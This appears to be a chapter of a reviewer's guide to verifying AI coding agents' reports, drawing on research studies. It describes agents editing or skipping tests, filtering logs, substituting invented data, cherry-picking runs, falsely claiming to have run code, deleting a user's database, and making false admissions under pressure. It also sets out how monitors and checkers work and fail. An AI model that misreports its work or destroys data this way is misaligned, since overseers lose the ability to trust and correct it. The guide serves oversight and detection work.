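A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the agent left out a change it made or a failure it encountered. Nothing in the report will look wrong, so the reviewer has to find the missing information elsewhere.

| What the agent leaves out | Where to look | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Some of its changes, because it gives a summary instead of the diff | The full diff against the starting version | Files the summary doesn't account for, especially deletions and settings |
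| Edits to tests | The test files in that diff, and the test counts before and after | Skipped or deleted tests, weaker requirements |
| Unfavourable lines of output | The command, its exit code and the unfiltered log | Filters that kept only part of the output |
| That the data is invented or incomplete | The code that loads the data | Fixed values, sample files, row limits |
| Failed attempts | The trace | The number of runs and the result of each |

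### A summary in place of the diff

A list of changes is quicker to read than a diff, but the agent chose what to put on it. In the date parser example, the agent might also have changed the project's time zone setting to get a test to pass. The report "Fixed the date parser and updated 12 callers" could still be true, but the developer would learn about the setting only from the diff.

A reviewer who runs `git diff` on its own will miss changes that the agent has already committed and new files that git isn't tracking. Adding the hash of the starting commit to the command includes the committed changes, and `git status` lists the untracked files. Neither command shows changes to a database or to files that git is set to ignore, so the reviewer needs the trace for those.

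If the diff is long, the reviewer can start with the list of changed files and mark the ones the summary doesn't explain. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared agents' pull requests with people's and found that agents' descriptions generally matched their diffs in meaning. It suggests looking more closely at pull requests that delete a lot of code or touch many files, but presents this as an idea that needs more research. A description that matches the diff well overall can still omit an important change, for example by covering eleven changed files and leaving out the twelfth.

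### Edited and disabled tests

Suppose the developer reruns the 212 tests on the date parser and three fail. The agent goes back to work and reports, "Fixed the remaining failures, all tests pass." The diff contains this change to a test:

```diff
- assert parse_date("03/04/2026") == date(2026, 4, 3)
+ assert parse_date("03/04/2026") is not None
```

The old test required the parser to return 3 April, but the new one accepts any date, so a parser that mixes up days and months will pass. The agent has also marked the other two failing tests with `@pytest.mark.skip`, which tells `pytest` not to run them. The output is now `210 passed, 2 skipped`, with exit code 0.

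Rerunning the tests doesn't expose this problem, because the reviewer gets the same output as the agent. Comparing the counts reveals the two skipped tests, since 212 tests ran before and only 210 run now. To catch the weakened test as well, the reviewer can restore the test files from the starting commit in a separate copy of the project and run them against the new code.

When an old test fails, someone has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. Agents often have a good reason to edit tests. For example, if the developer asked for American dates, a test that requires another format is wrong and the agent should change it. The new test should still fail if the original fault comes back. A developer who knows about the edit can check this, but one who reads only "all tests pass" has no reason to.

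An agent can also weaken a check without editing any test file. It can change the settings that determine which tests run, or commit with `--no-verify`, which skips the checks some projects run before each commit. A reviewer can see a settings change in the diff but can find `--no-verify` only in the trace.

### Output cut down to a favourable line

The "All clean" report mentioned earlier shows how a filter can hide a failure. Yang and colleagues describe how the agent ran the code checker Biome and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". This left one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." Based on that line and the successful build and translation checks, the agent declared everything clean.

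The later check that found the formatting error also showed that Biome can print the same summary line when it has found problems. "No fixes applied" means only that Biome changed nothing. The agent's filter would have removed any line that described an error.

A filter can hide the exit code too. If an agent runs a command such as `biome check . | grep Checked`, the shell normally returns the exit code of `grep`, the filter. That code is 0 whenever `grep` finds a matching line, even if Biome ended with an error. Adding `|| true` to a command makes the exit code 0 even when the command fails, and adding `2>/dev/null` discards error messages. The reviewer should run the command again without these additions and then print its exit code with `echo $?`.

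An agent can reasonably shorten a log of several thousand lines, and most filters are harmless. The reviewer should worry only when the remaining lines would have looked the same if the claim were false.

### Placeholder data presented as real

An agent that can't get real data may use sample values instead and not report it. *The Claude Code Problem No One Warns You About* relays an unnamed developer's account of a possible case with Claude Code. The app ran and showed data, but the agent may have switched to fixed sample data after a request to an outside service failed. The account is second-hand and weak evidence, but the suggested check is sensible. Reviewers can look for something that only live data could produce, such as a current timestamp or a record count that changes between requests.

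*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides firmer evidence from a controlled study of two agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out machine learning projects from the first idea to a finished paper. The researchers invented the task, predicting labels for sequences of coloured shapes, so that no model could have seen it in training.

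In one experiment, researchers secretly changed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data to wrong ones, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. In 20 projects, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy three times and 97.48% once. In the projects with these scores, it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and the finished papers sometimes did not disclose this.

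Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 projects and did not disclose it in either paper. In one, it used a subset of the data and scored 71%, just above the limit of 70%. In the other, it made up a data set, which it explained in its log as a way to speed up training or prototyping, and scored 66%, which would not have seemed suspicious. To find this kind of substitution, the reviewer has to read the code that loads the data and look for functions that generate samples, limits on the number of rows, and code that runs when a request fails.

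### Reporting only the best run

An agent can also mislead with real data by running an experiment many times and reporting only the best result. If a method has no effect, a statistical test at the usual 5% threshold still has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the positive result can't tell whether the agent ran one test or 20.

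Luo and colleagues examined how the two research agents choose between results. Each agent tries several versions of a method, and an internal scoring step then picks the most promising. In good practice, a method learns from training data, researchers compare versions on validation data, and they use the test data only once at the end. If test scores influence the choice of version, the final score will tend to be too high. The experiment had four steps:

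1. Take five versions of a method from one project, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data.
2. Record which version the agent's scoring step chooses.
3. Reverse the test scores, so that the best version on the other data now has the worst test score, and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Let the scoring step choose again.

The researchers did this with 20 projects per agent and repeated each choice ten times. A scoring step that did not use the test scores would have chosen the same versions before and after the reversal.

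| Agent | Version chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation data | 0.0% | 49.0% |

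Test scores influenced both agents, but they influenced The AI Scientist v2 far more. The experiment measured how the agents choose between results, so it doesn't show how often their finished papers leave out failed runs. The bias may also come from the software's design, which gives the scoring step access to the test scores.

Shah described the findings more strongly in a conference talk. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he said the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly and hid all but the best of several runs. The published evidence supports undisclosed data changes and biased selection better than it supports deliberate hiding.

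Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect selective reporting in 200 projects, half of which had the problem. Given only the finished paper, it caught 32% of the affected projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound ones. Given the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. Its accuracy rose from 53.5%, close to guessing, to 70.0%.

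Results were similar across all four problems in the study, which also included choosing easy test data, training on test data and misusing measures of performance. Overall accuracy rose from 51.4% to 74.0%, although the researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand. The experiment doesn't show how well people would do, but a person with only the paper would lack the same information. Someone with the log can count the runs and compare the total with the number in the paper.

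### How much ordinary reports leave out

Agents leave much out of their reports even when the work is good. The most detailed evidence comes from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a measure called CTXGAP. In the study, an agent worked on 37 faults from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in Python projects. The agent had to investigate each fault, repair it, test the repair and report the result, then assess the remaining risks.

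After each of these four stages, a language model extracted facts about the state of the work, including failures, decisions and risks, from the full record and turned them into questions with reference answers. The analysis used 4,799 of these questions. A model then tried to answer them from different parts of the record, and a judge model gave each answer full, half or no credit.

| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
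|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| The terminal record | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full context, including the agent's reasoning | 167,389 | 92.7% |

Answers based on the reports alone therefore scored 40.7 percentage points lower than answers based on the full context. The terminal record closed about half of this gap but was nearly four times as long as the reports. When the researchers asked the agent the questions, it scored 93.6%, so it could supply the missing information.

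All the readers were models, and many of the questions may have concerned details that no developer needs. Xu and colleagues therefore had two models judge which questions in a sample would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both considered relevant, the gap was still 36.1 points. The 37 tasks weren't a random sample, but the gap was larger, at 46.2 points, in 39 further tasks. Separate measurements with DeepSeek models on the original 37 runs gave a gap of 39.8 points.

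Of the 37 repairs, 30 passed hidden tests. The gap after the final stage was still 34.8 points for these 30, almost the same as for all 37 (34.5 points). There is therefore no sign that incomplete reports indicate failed work, though seven failures are too few for a firm comparison.

### Mentioned without enough detail

Much of the missing information is detail about things the agent did mention. In one task on Django, a Python web framework, the agent wrote two scripts to test its repair. `fake_psql.py` stood in for the database program `psql` and printed the settings it received. `e2e_check.py` ran Django's database command both with and without a password. The agent reported using a fake `psql` for an end-to-end test, but it didn't name the scripts or explain what each one did.

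When asked which scripts the agent had created and what they were for, the model answered correctly all three times with the full context, but never with the reports alone. Two people examined 195 cases of missing information and estimated that "mentioned but insufficient" facts like these made up 55% and 59% of the gap. Facts the agent hadn't mentioned at all made up 42% and 34%.

Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of additions to the reports in 99 such cases. Mentioning the same matter again changed the score by −0.2 points, indistinguishable from no effect. After a second reference to a fake `psql`, the reader still doesn't know what `e2e_check.py` tested. Adding evidence from the trace, such as a command and its output, raised the score by 18.9 points compared with the bare mention. The researchers could see the answers when they chose this evidence. Without the 11 cases where it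 most closely repeated the answer, the gain was 13.8 points.

A sentence such as "I also ran an end-to-end check" is of little use to a reviewer, who needs to know what ran, under what conditions and with what result.

Agents left out failures more often than any other category of information. An automatic classifier judged that 89% of the gap on questions about failures came from information the reports hadn't conveyed, compared with 55% for questions about progress, though it sometimes counted a vague mention as not conveyed. In one task, the agent temporarily removed its own repair to test the original code for comparison. The command failed before any test ran, so the agent restored the repair and tried again. It reported the eventual results but not the failed attempt.

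A second, more serious omission occurred in another Django task. The agent worked out that its change could cause a server error on some sites with custom user accounts. The error would appear when someone changed their password and then visited the site from another device. The user had asked for an assessment of the remaining risks, but the agent's reports didn't make clear when this error would occur.

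### Brevity and concealment

Concealment means leaving something out of a report so that the reader won't act on it. An omission alone doesn't prove concealment, because agents leave out most of what they do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports with the logs of real coding sessions. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so most actions had to go unmentioned.

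Omission is a very weak sign of bad work, since the share of unmentioned actions was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Lack of space doesn't fully explain the omissions, though, because the agent could have given more useful information at about the same length. When Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full context rewrite reports without making them much longer or shorter, readers' scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5%.

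An omission can also look self-serving when it isn't. Luo and colleagues gave their research agents two equally valid measures of accuracy. When the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 projects. In ten of them, the researchers had arranged the data so that this measure gave the worse result. A reader who saw only one of the other ten papers might have suspected the agent of picking the better number, but it was following the order of the list.

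Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. This pattern doesn't require an intention to deceive. Their method sorted actions into only six broad types, so it can't identify which details were wrong. However, agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps, so if an agent posted a plan at the start, reviewers can check whether it carried out each step.

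No published study appears to have measured how often agents avoid showing their changes. Xu and colleagues measured missing information, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted unmentioned actions. Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with diffs in pull requests, where reviewers can always see the diff. The rates of misrepresented success given earlier don't measure this either. Researchers would need to record how often agents respond with something else when a user asks to see the changes.

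When a report leaves out the diff, the reviewer has reason to open it or ask the agent for it, but the omission isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The contents of the diff matter more than why the agent left it out. Two skipped tests make "all tests pass" misleading, whatever the agent intended. The risk of a server error doesn't contradict any claim in the report, but the developer has to deal with it before accepting the change. The failed comparison run needs no action if the diff shows that the repair is back in place.

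## Questioning the agent and correcting the record

When a report leaves a reviewer in doubt, they can ask the agent about it, which takes little effort and often works. Xu and colleagues found that an agent could answer 93.6% of their questions about the state of the work, including many that its reports had left open. But the answers come from the same model that wrote the report, so the reviewer should ask for details they can check against a record.

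### What to ask for

| Request | What the reviewer gets | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact command and its raw output | Text to search for in the trace | The same command and output in a tool result, after the last relevant change |
| The diff against the starting version | A list of changes to compare with the task | The reviewer's own `git diff` |
| The full path, repository, branch and commit hash | The place where the work should be | The file, branch or live service itself |
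| What the agent did not check | Gaps to test first | Nothing, since this list may be incomplete too |
| A fresh run outside the agent's session | A new result on a known version | The output of that run |

This order saves work because each answer helps with the next step. The reviewer learns what to rerun from the command, which tests matter from the diff, and which version to run them on from the hash.

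In the date parser example, if asked for the command and output behind its second report, the agent could truthfully reply with `pytest` and `212 passed`. The developer would find both in the trace, but they would appear before the agent's last edit. The diff would show 12 altered calls, as promised, and the hash would lead to the commit from step 18.

A reviewer can ask the agent what it has not checked. If the agent admits a gap, such as not having run the tests since its last edit, the reviewer knows what to test. An answer of "nothing" doesn't establish that the agent checked everything, so the reviewer still has reason to test the work.

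The developer can then create a clean copy of the committed version with `git worktree add`, followed by a new folder name and the hash, and run `pytest` there to see whether all 212 tests pass. This would be the first time anyone has tested the committed code. The clean copy also leaves out any file the agent forgot to commit, so it can expose a fault that doesn't show up in the agent's own folder.

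A separate process can do the same job. Many projects use a continuous integration service, which runs the tests on its own machine whenever somebody uploads a change. A second agent can also run them, but the reviewer should then read the output of that agent's tool calls, because its report also needs checking.

### Answers that repeat the false claim

Output that an agent pastes into an answer is an unverified claim until the reviewer finds it in the trace, just like output pasted into a report. If the agent says it has just rerun the tests, the trace should contain a tool call made after the reviewer's question.

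The best-known example is from April 2025, when Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model in more than 1,000 conversations. In 71 of them, the model claimed to have run code on a laptop it did not have. When challenged, it often defended the claim with an elaborate explanation instead of withdrawing it. The model is now old, and a test that looks for false claims can't show how common they were in ordinary use.

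Newer models can do the same. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run code and stood by the claim when the user asked about it directly.

An agent can also be wrong about what is impossible. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a user's database and told him that it couldn't be restored, but he was able to recover the data. If an agent says that something is lost or can't be undone, a reviewer should try the recovery or ask the provider before accepting the claim.

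### How much a direct question reveals

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* measured how well different methods detect whether Qwen3.6-27B has behaved badly. The five tests covered behaviours such as falsely claiming to have run code, attempting to cheat on coding tasks, and changing answers to please the user.

| Who answers the question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, in a follow-up question | 0.776 |
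| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| The model after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| The model after training to describe its own behaviour | 0.877 |
| A separate "observer" role in the model, with the same training | 0.907 |

Asking directly worked much better than guessing, but it was the weakest method in the table. The observer shares the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but has its own channel for questions and answers. During training, for example, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to adopt some habit and trained the observer to identify it from the assistant's reply. Larger outside models given the same training scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights helps.

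The observer did only about as well as the best existing method on the test most relevant here, which included false claims of running code. The experiment also covered only one model, and its test of cheating on coding tasks had 40 cases.

Reviewers usually can't retrain an agent, but they can change how they question it. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found that a model was better at spotting false statements in a quoted transcript than at admitting them in a follow-up question. It may therefore help to paste the report and the relevant tool output into a new session, where the model has no earlier answers to defend, and ask which statements the output doesn't support.

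### Training models to admit faults

Developers have also tried to make the answers themselves more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

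During training, one score rewards the main answer for being correct, helpful and safe, and a separate score rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault never lowers the main answer's score, so the model has no incentive to hide it. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong, and then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

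In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions, so the share of violations it hid could be higher. If it had broken instructions in 20% of all cases, for example, it would have hidden 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation. This is encouraging, though OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept and says it has not trained it at large scale.

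Most of the missed violations went unreported because the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. This seriously limits what a reviewer can learn by questioning an agent about its report. Some agents in the broken-tool experiment, for example, accepted half a table as the whole table, and an agent can't admit an error it hasn't noticed.

The Anthropic researchers used a different method, which they call honesty fine-tuning. They generated conversations in which a model was instructed to deceive, for instance by playing down dangerous brake faults to a driver. The user then asked whether the advice had been honest, and the researchers trained the model on replies that admitted it hadn't been. They tested the result in five unrelated settings where Claude models gave dishonest answers. In three of those settings, the dishonesty came from special training.

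| Measure | Before | After honesty fine-tuning | With special prompts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 27% | 52% | 65% |

The best combination of training and prompts also made the models better at classifying their own statements as true or false, raising the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88. The models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, were old by 2026, and the settings were deliberately artificial.

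A related method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, trained models to admit factual mistakes in answers to simple questions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), these models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. None of this work measured whether the training makes an agent's report on a long coding task more accurate, so reviewers can't yet treat such training as a reason to accept an agent's answer.

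### Why an admission is weak evidence

Models sometimes admit to faults they didn't commit, so a reply such as "You're right, I never ran the tests" can also be false. An agent that acts on a false admission may damage correct work.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 365 tasks. In each one, the agent either completed work correctly or took over correct work with supporting evidence. A message, file or other input then falsely blamed the work for a later problem. The facts that would have disproved the accusation were in an outside system that the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

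The researchers counted how often the agent accepted at least part of the blame. They also ran a fixed set of checks on the final state to see whether the agent had broken anything. These are the results for six of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code:

| Model | Accepted blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
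| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed an approved security certificate for a connection problem. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the certificate for secure connections and that no replacement was available, then removed it anyway. The two Claude models damaged work more than twice as often as they accepted blame. Reviewers should therefore check the diff again after challenging an agent, even if the agent defends the original work.

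Agents were also somewhat worse at using the available evidence just after finishing the work, which is when a reviewer is most likely to question them.

A rule in the agent's instructions required it to have new evidence that it could check in its workspace before undoing or deleting verified work. With GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the rule cut the share of runs in which the agent accepted blame from 39.4% to 17.3%, and the share in which it caused damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. But every accusation in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether the rule also makes agents resist justified complaints.

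In question-and-answer tests, models change some of their answers under mild pressure. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and abandoned 13–27.5% of their initially correct judgments when the user asserted something false.

Such changes can also be improvements. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the wrong answers that a model corrects after a challenge and the right answers that it abandons. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected, and *k* the share of right answers abandoned. The challenge adds (1 − *p*)*c* to accuracy and subtracts *pk*, so it helps only if *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For example, if a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones, a challenge helps only when fewer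 than 75% of the answers were right at first.

The length allowed for a model's reply also affects its accuracy. When Qwen models had to answer a challenge within 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), their accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it rose by 3.8 to 5.7 percentage points, mainly because the models corrected more of their mistakes. A reviewer who demands a yes or no may therefore get a worse answer than one who lets the agent investigate first.

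Some admissions are false even when nobody has accused the agent. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. They then had the model write the user's next message. The message described the solution as wrong after 77% of wrong solutions and 40% of correct ones. If half the solutions had been wrong, about a third of these admissions would have been false.

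Some models are also poor at describing themselves, so their admissions may be little more than guesses. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found this weakness in Llama 3.3 70B, the model researchers have most often used as the basis for models trained to lie.

Reviewers can learn even less from an apology. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models kept their original claim in 58.7% of the replies that contained an apology and 68.1% of those that didn't. They apologised more often when the user objected more strongly. A reviewer who reads "I apologise for the confusion" still has to check whether the agent has changed its claim.

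Some confessions are genuine. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results alongside three false or unsupported claims about how an experiment worked, all in the same confident tone. The author noticed inconsistencies, challenged the model and checked the source documents. The model then admitted that it had made up all three claims. The source documents make this admission credible. The model's explanation that it made up the claims "to sound complete" may be right, but the documents can't confirm it.

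A reviewer should ask for a record without suggesting the answer. "Show me the command that ran the tests" is better than "You never ran the tests, did you?" because a model can answer the second just by agreeing. If the agent admits a fault, the reviewer should identify the missing or conflicting record before letting the agent undo anything.

### What to do after confirming a false claim

Once a record shows that a claim is false, the reviewer has four things to do.

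1. **Treat the other claims from the same run as unchecked.** More than half of the false reports that Yang and colleagues found in their random sample contained more than one false claim.
2. **Correct every copy of the claim.** It may be in a commit message, a pull request description, a status file, an email or the notes that the agent keeps for its next session. In the case of the miscounted to-do items, the agent had to correct the total in a project file as well as in the conversation.
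3. **Finish the missing work.** Changing the report doesn't add the tests or deliver the code.
4. **Verify the result.** The check should be the one that would have exposed the original claim.

Copies of the claim matter because the next agent may have no other source, as the compaction case showed. Searching the project for a distinctive phrase or number from the claim will find most copies in files. It won't find copies in messages that people have already received, so those people need a correction.

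Yang and colleagues recommend that a correction name the claim it replaces, keep what the evidence supports, and state what remains to be done and which record would confirm it. For the date parser, the correction could read: "I reported that all 212 tests pass. They passed before my last edit, and I have not run them since. All 12 callers are updated and committed. A test run on that commit is still needed."

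An agent that withdraws everything it said can also mislead reviewers. The report that counted seven new tooltips was wrong about one chart button. If the agent had withdrawn the whole claim, reviewers would not have known about the real progress elsewhere, and someone might have repeated that work.

### A wrong delivery, from challenge to repair

One case that Yang and colleagues traced shows why the final check matters. The agent reported a pull request as "Done" after 225 tests had passed. The pull request came from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the project, but the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository.

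1. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.
2. The agent looked up which branch the pull request tracked and which commit was its head, meaning the latest commit on that branch.
3. It pushed the work again under the branch name it expected. The head did not change.
4. It discovered that both the name and the repository mattered, and that its work had gone to the main repository instead of the fork.
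5. It connected to the fork, fetched the branch and pushed the merge commit there.
6. It checked the pull request again. The head was now the merge commit, and there were no conflicts.

After step 3, the agent could easily have reported "Done" a second time and cited another push as evidence. Only the pull request showed that the work still hadn't arrived. The 225 passing tests didn't reveal the fault because they tested the code, and the fault was in its delivery. Asking the agent for the repository, branch and commit would have pointed to the problem sooner, since the reviewer could have compared the answer with the pull request's page.

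### The cost of a follow-up

Yang and colleagues measured the work needed to deal with 286 reporting problems after users challenged them. The totals include checking, explaining, repairing and testing, but not unrelated work in the same session.

| Measure | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35.2 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded time, in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

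A typical case therefore took under six minutes, but a few long ones raised the mean to more than twice that. These figures include only the time when the model was responding or a tool was running. They exclude the time users spent reading, testing and writing their next message, so users probably spent longer than this on each case. The sample also includes only cases in which the agent eventually admitted or corrected the claim, and disputes in which it never did may have taken longer.

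A language model that labelled the users' messages found dissatisfaction in 40.3% of them, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. The figure was still 30.7% when the users' first challenges were excluded. The false claims may not account for the whole difference, because broken software annoys people even when the agent reports it accurately.

Some of the unhappy messages were the most useful. One user wrote that he had rebuilt the program, tried it with a new checkpoint, and found it "broken still". These details gave the agent a specific case to reproduce and the user a way to test the next claim of a fix.

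## Checking reports automatically

Software can compare a report with the trace before a person reads it. The simplest checkers are code that applies fixed rules. Others are classifiers trained on past runs, or LLM judges, which are language models that assess another model's work.

| Checker | How it works | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | Looks for the report's values, paths or steps in the trace | Structured tool outputs and rules that suit the task | Very little per report, but somebody has to write the rules |
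| Trained classifier | Scores a run by its resemblance to past false reports | Past runs of the same kind with known outcomes | About a millisecond per run, plus the work of labelling examples |
| LLM judge | Reads the report, usually with the trace, and gives a verdict | A capable model and a record to read | Seconds per run, and more for long traces |

### Checks written in code

A program can check some claims just by searching the tool records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) identifies false claims about execution this way, using records the agent already had in its context. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims in which agents said they had fixed a fault, and 40% of the claims about code failed. Ten claims are far too few to give a reliable rate.

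Numbers are harder to check, because an agent can correctly calculate a total that no tool returned. Kaynar and colleagues deal with this in a four-stage check of the agent's final answer, which they call a cascade:

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears, the answer fails.
2. **Surface.** If the answer states no value, code asks the agent to state its result and checks again on the next turn.
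3. **Recompute.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs. This happens before the grounding stage can reject anything, so that a correct total doesn't fail for being new.
4. **Drift.** A language model looks at the remaining answers and decides only whether they address a different question from the one in the task.

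A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an instruction, and the agent may revise it once.

Suppose an agent has to report the total value of the orders placed in March. It queries a database and receives four rows, worth 1,200, 850, 2,300 and 650. These add up to 5,000. The cascade would treat possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| "The March orders total 5,000." | Passes. No tool returned 5,000, but it matches the recalculated sum. |
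| "The March orders total 5,400." | Fails at the recompute stage. |
| "I have calculated the March total." | The surface stage asks for the number. |
| "The April orders total 1,600", after the agent retrieved April's rows by mistake | Passes the code stages, because the sum is right for those rows. The drift stage should reject it. |
| "The March orders total 5,000", when the table really holds eight rows and the tool returned four | Passes every stage, although the total is wrong. |

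The cascade was part of a larger monitor. Once an error appeared in a run, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also reviewed the trace after every step and could give the agent up to five instructions, such as to stop repeating a call that would never work. This supervision accounted for most of the extra model calls, averaging 6.4 per run, while the agent itself took about 11 steps. The final cascade added at most one model call.

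The full monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers by more than ten percentage points:

| Setup | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Instruction never to invent a value | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% |
| Monitor without the drift stage | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

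The instruction reduced fabrication almost as much as the monitor without its drift stage, and it required adding only a sentence to the prompt. But it turned wrong answers into honest failures, while the monitor also helped agents find more correct answers. Kaynar and colleagues call the third setup "code-only" but describe it only as having the drift stage switched off, so the results don't show how much the code stages would achieve without the step-by-step supervision.

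The benefit also varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Some mistakes came from the recompute stage, which rejected correct answers when it misinterpreted the task, for example when the answer was a total converted into another unit.

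In an early version of the monitor, a language model decided whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the model was judging correctness it had no way to verify. The final version therefore gives the model a narrower question, and its prompt states that code has already checked the numbers and that the model must never reject an honest report of missing data.

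No stage of the cascade can detect that a tool returned only half a table. With partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the drift stage didn't reduce it (40.7%). The supervising model acted only after an error, so it never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. To catch the missing rows, the code would need an independent fact, such as a row count from the database.

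### Stricter rules and rules about order

The grounding stage rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the tool outputs. An agent could therefore pass this stage by reporting the correct March total along with an invented figure for February. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires every file path, identifier and number in the answer to appear in some tool output. This rule would catch the February figure, but it would also reject the correct total of 5,000 if the agent had added up the rows without a tool.

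They apply the rule to questions about where a function or class is in a code project. An agent can sometimes answer such a question correctly from memory without opening a file. A check of the answer alone would accept it, but the grounding rule rejects it because nothing in the trace supports it.

Elkoussy and Perez also write rules about the order of steps in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, G means "at every point" and F means "at that point or later". One of their examples requires a citation after every search. A rule for coding agents could take the same form:

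`G(edit → F test)`

The rule requires a test run at some point after every edit. The second report on the date parser would fail because the agent made its last edit after its test run. The rule doesn't show whether the edit was correct or whether the tests were any good, but a program can apply it consistently to thousands of traces.

### Classifiers trained on past runs

A classifier learns which words or actions were common in past false reports and uses them to score each new run, without looking up any of the claims.

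The AUROC of Advani's classifiers, described earlier, depends on how much the new runs differ from the old ones:

| What was new in the test | Customer service | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | 0.83–0.85 | 0.92–0.95 |
| The model that ran the agent | 0.90–0.91 | 0.86 |
| The business domain (airline or retail) | 0.66–0.70 | Not applicable |

The high customer service score for new models may be a little misleading, because all the models attempted the same tasks and the classifier could still have recognised the ones that agents often fail. A company that adopts a new model and also receives new kinds of request should expect a lower score. The age of the training data also matters. When Advani trained a classifier on runs from 2024 and tested it on newer runs, the AUROC was 0.73.

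Adding examples from the new domain can restore much of a classifier's lost performance. The simplest classifier scored 0.69 when moved between the airline and retail tasks. Its score rose to 0.79 with 50 false successes and 50 honest failures from the new domain, and to 0.83 with 100 of each. A more complex classifier got worse with the same examples, falling from 0.66 to 0.54, probably because it fitted them too closely.

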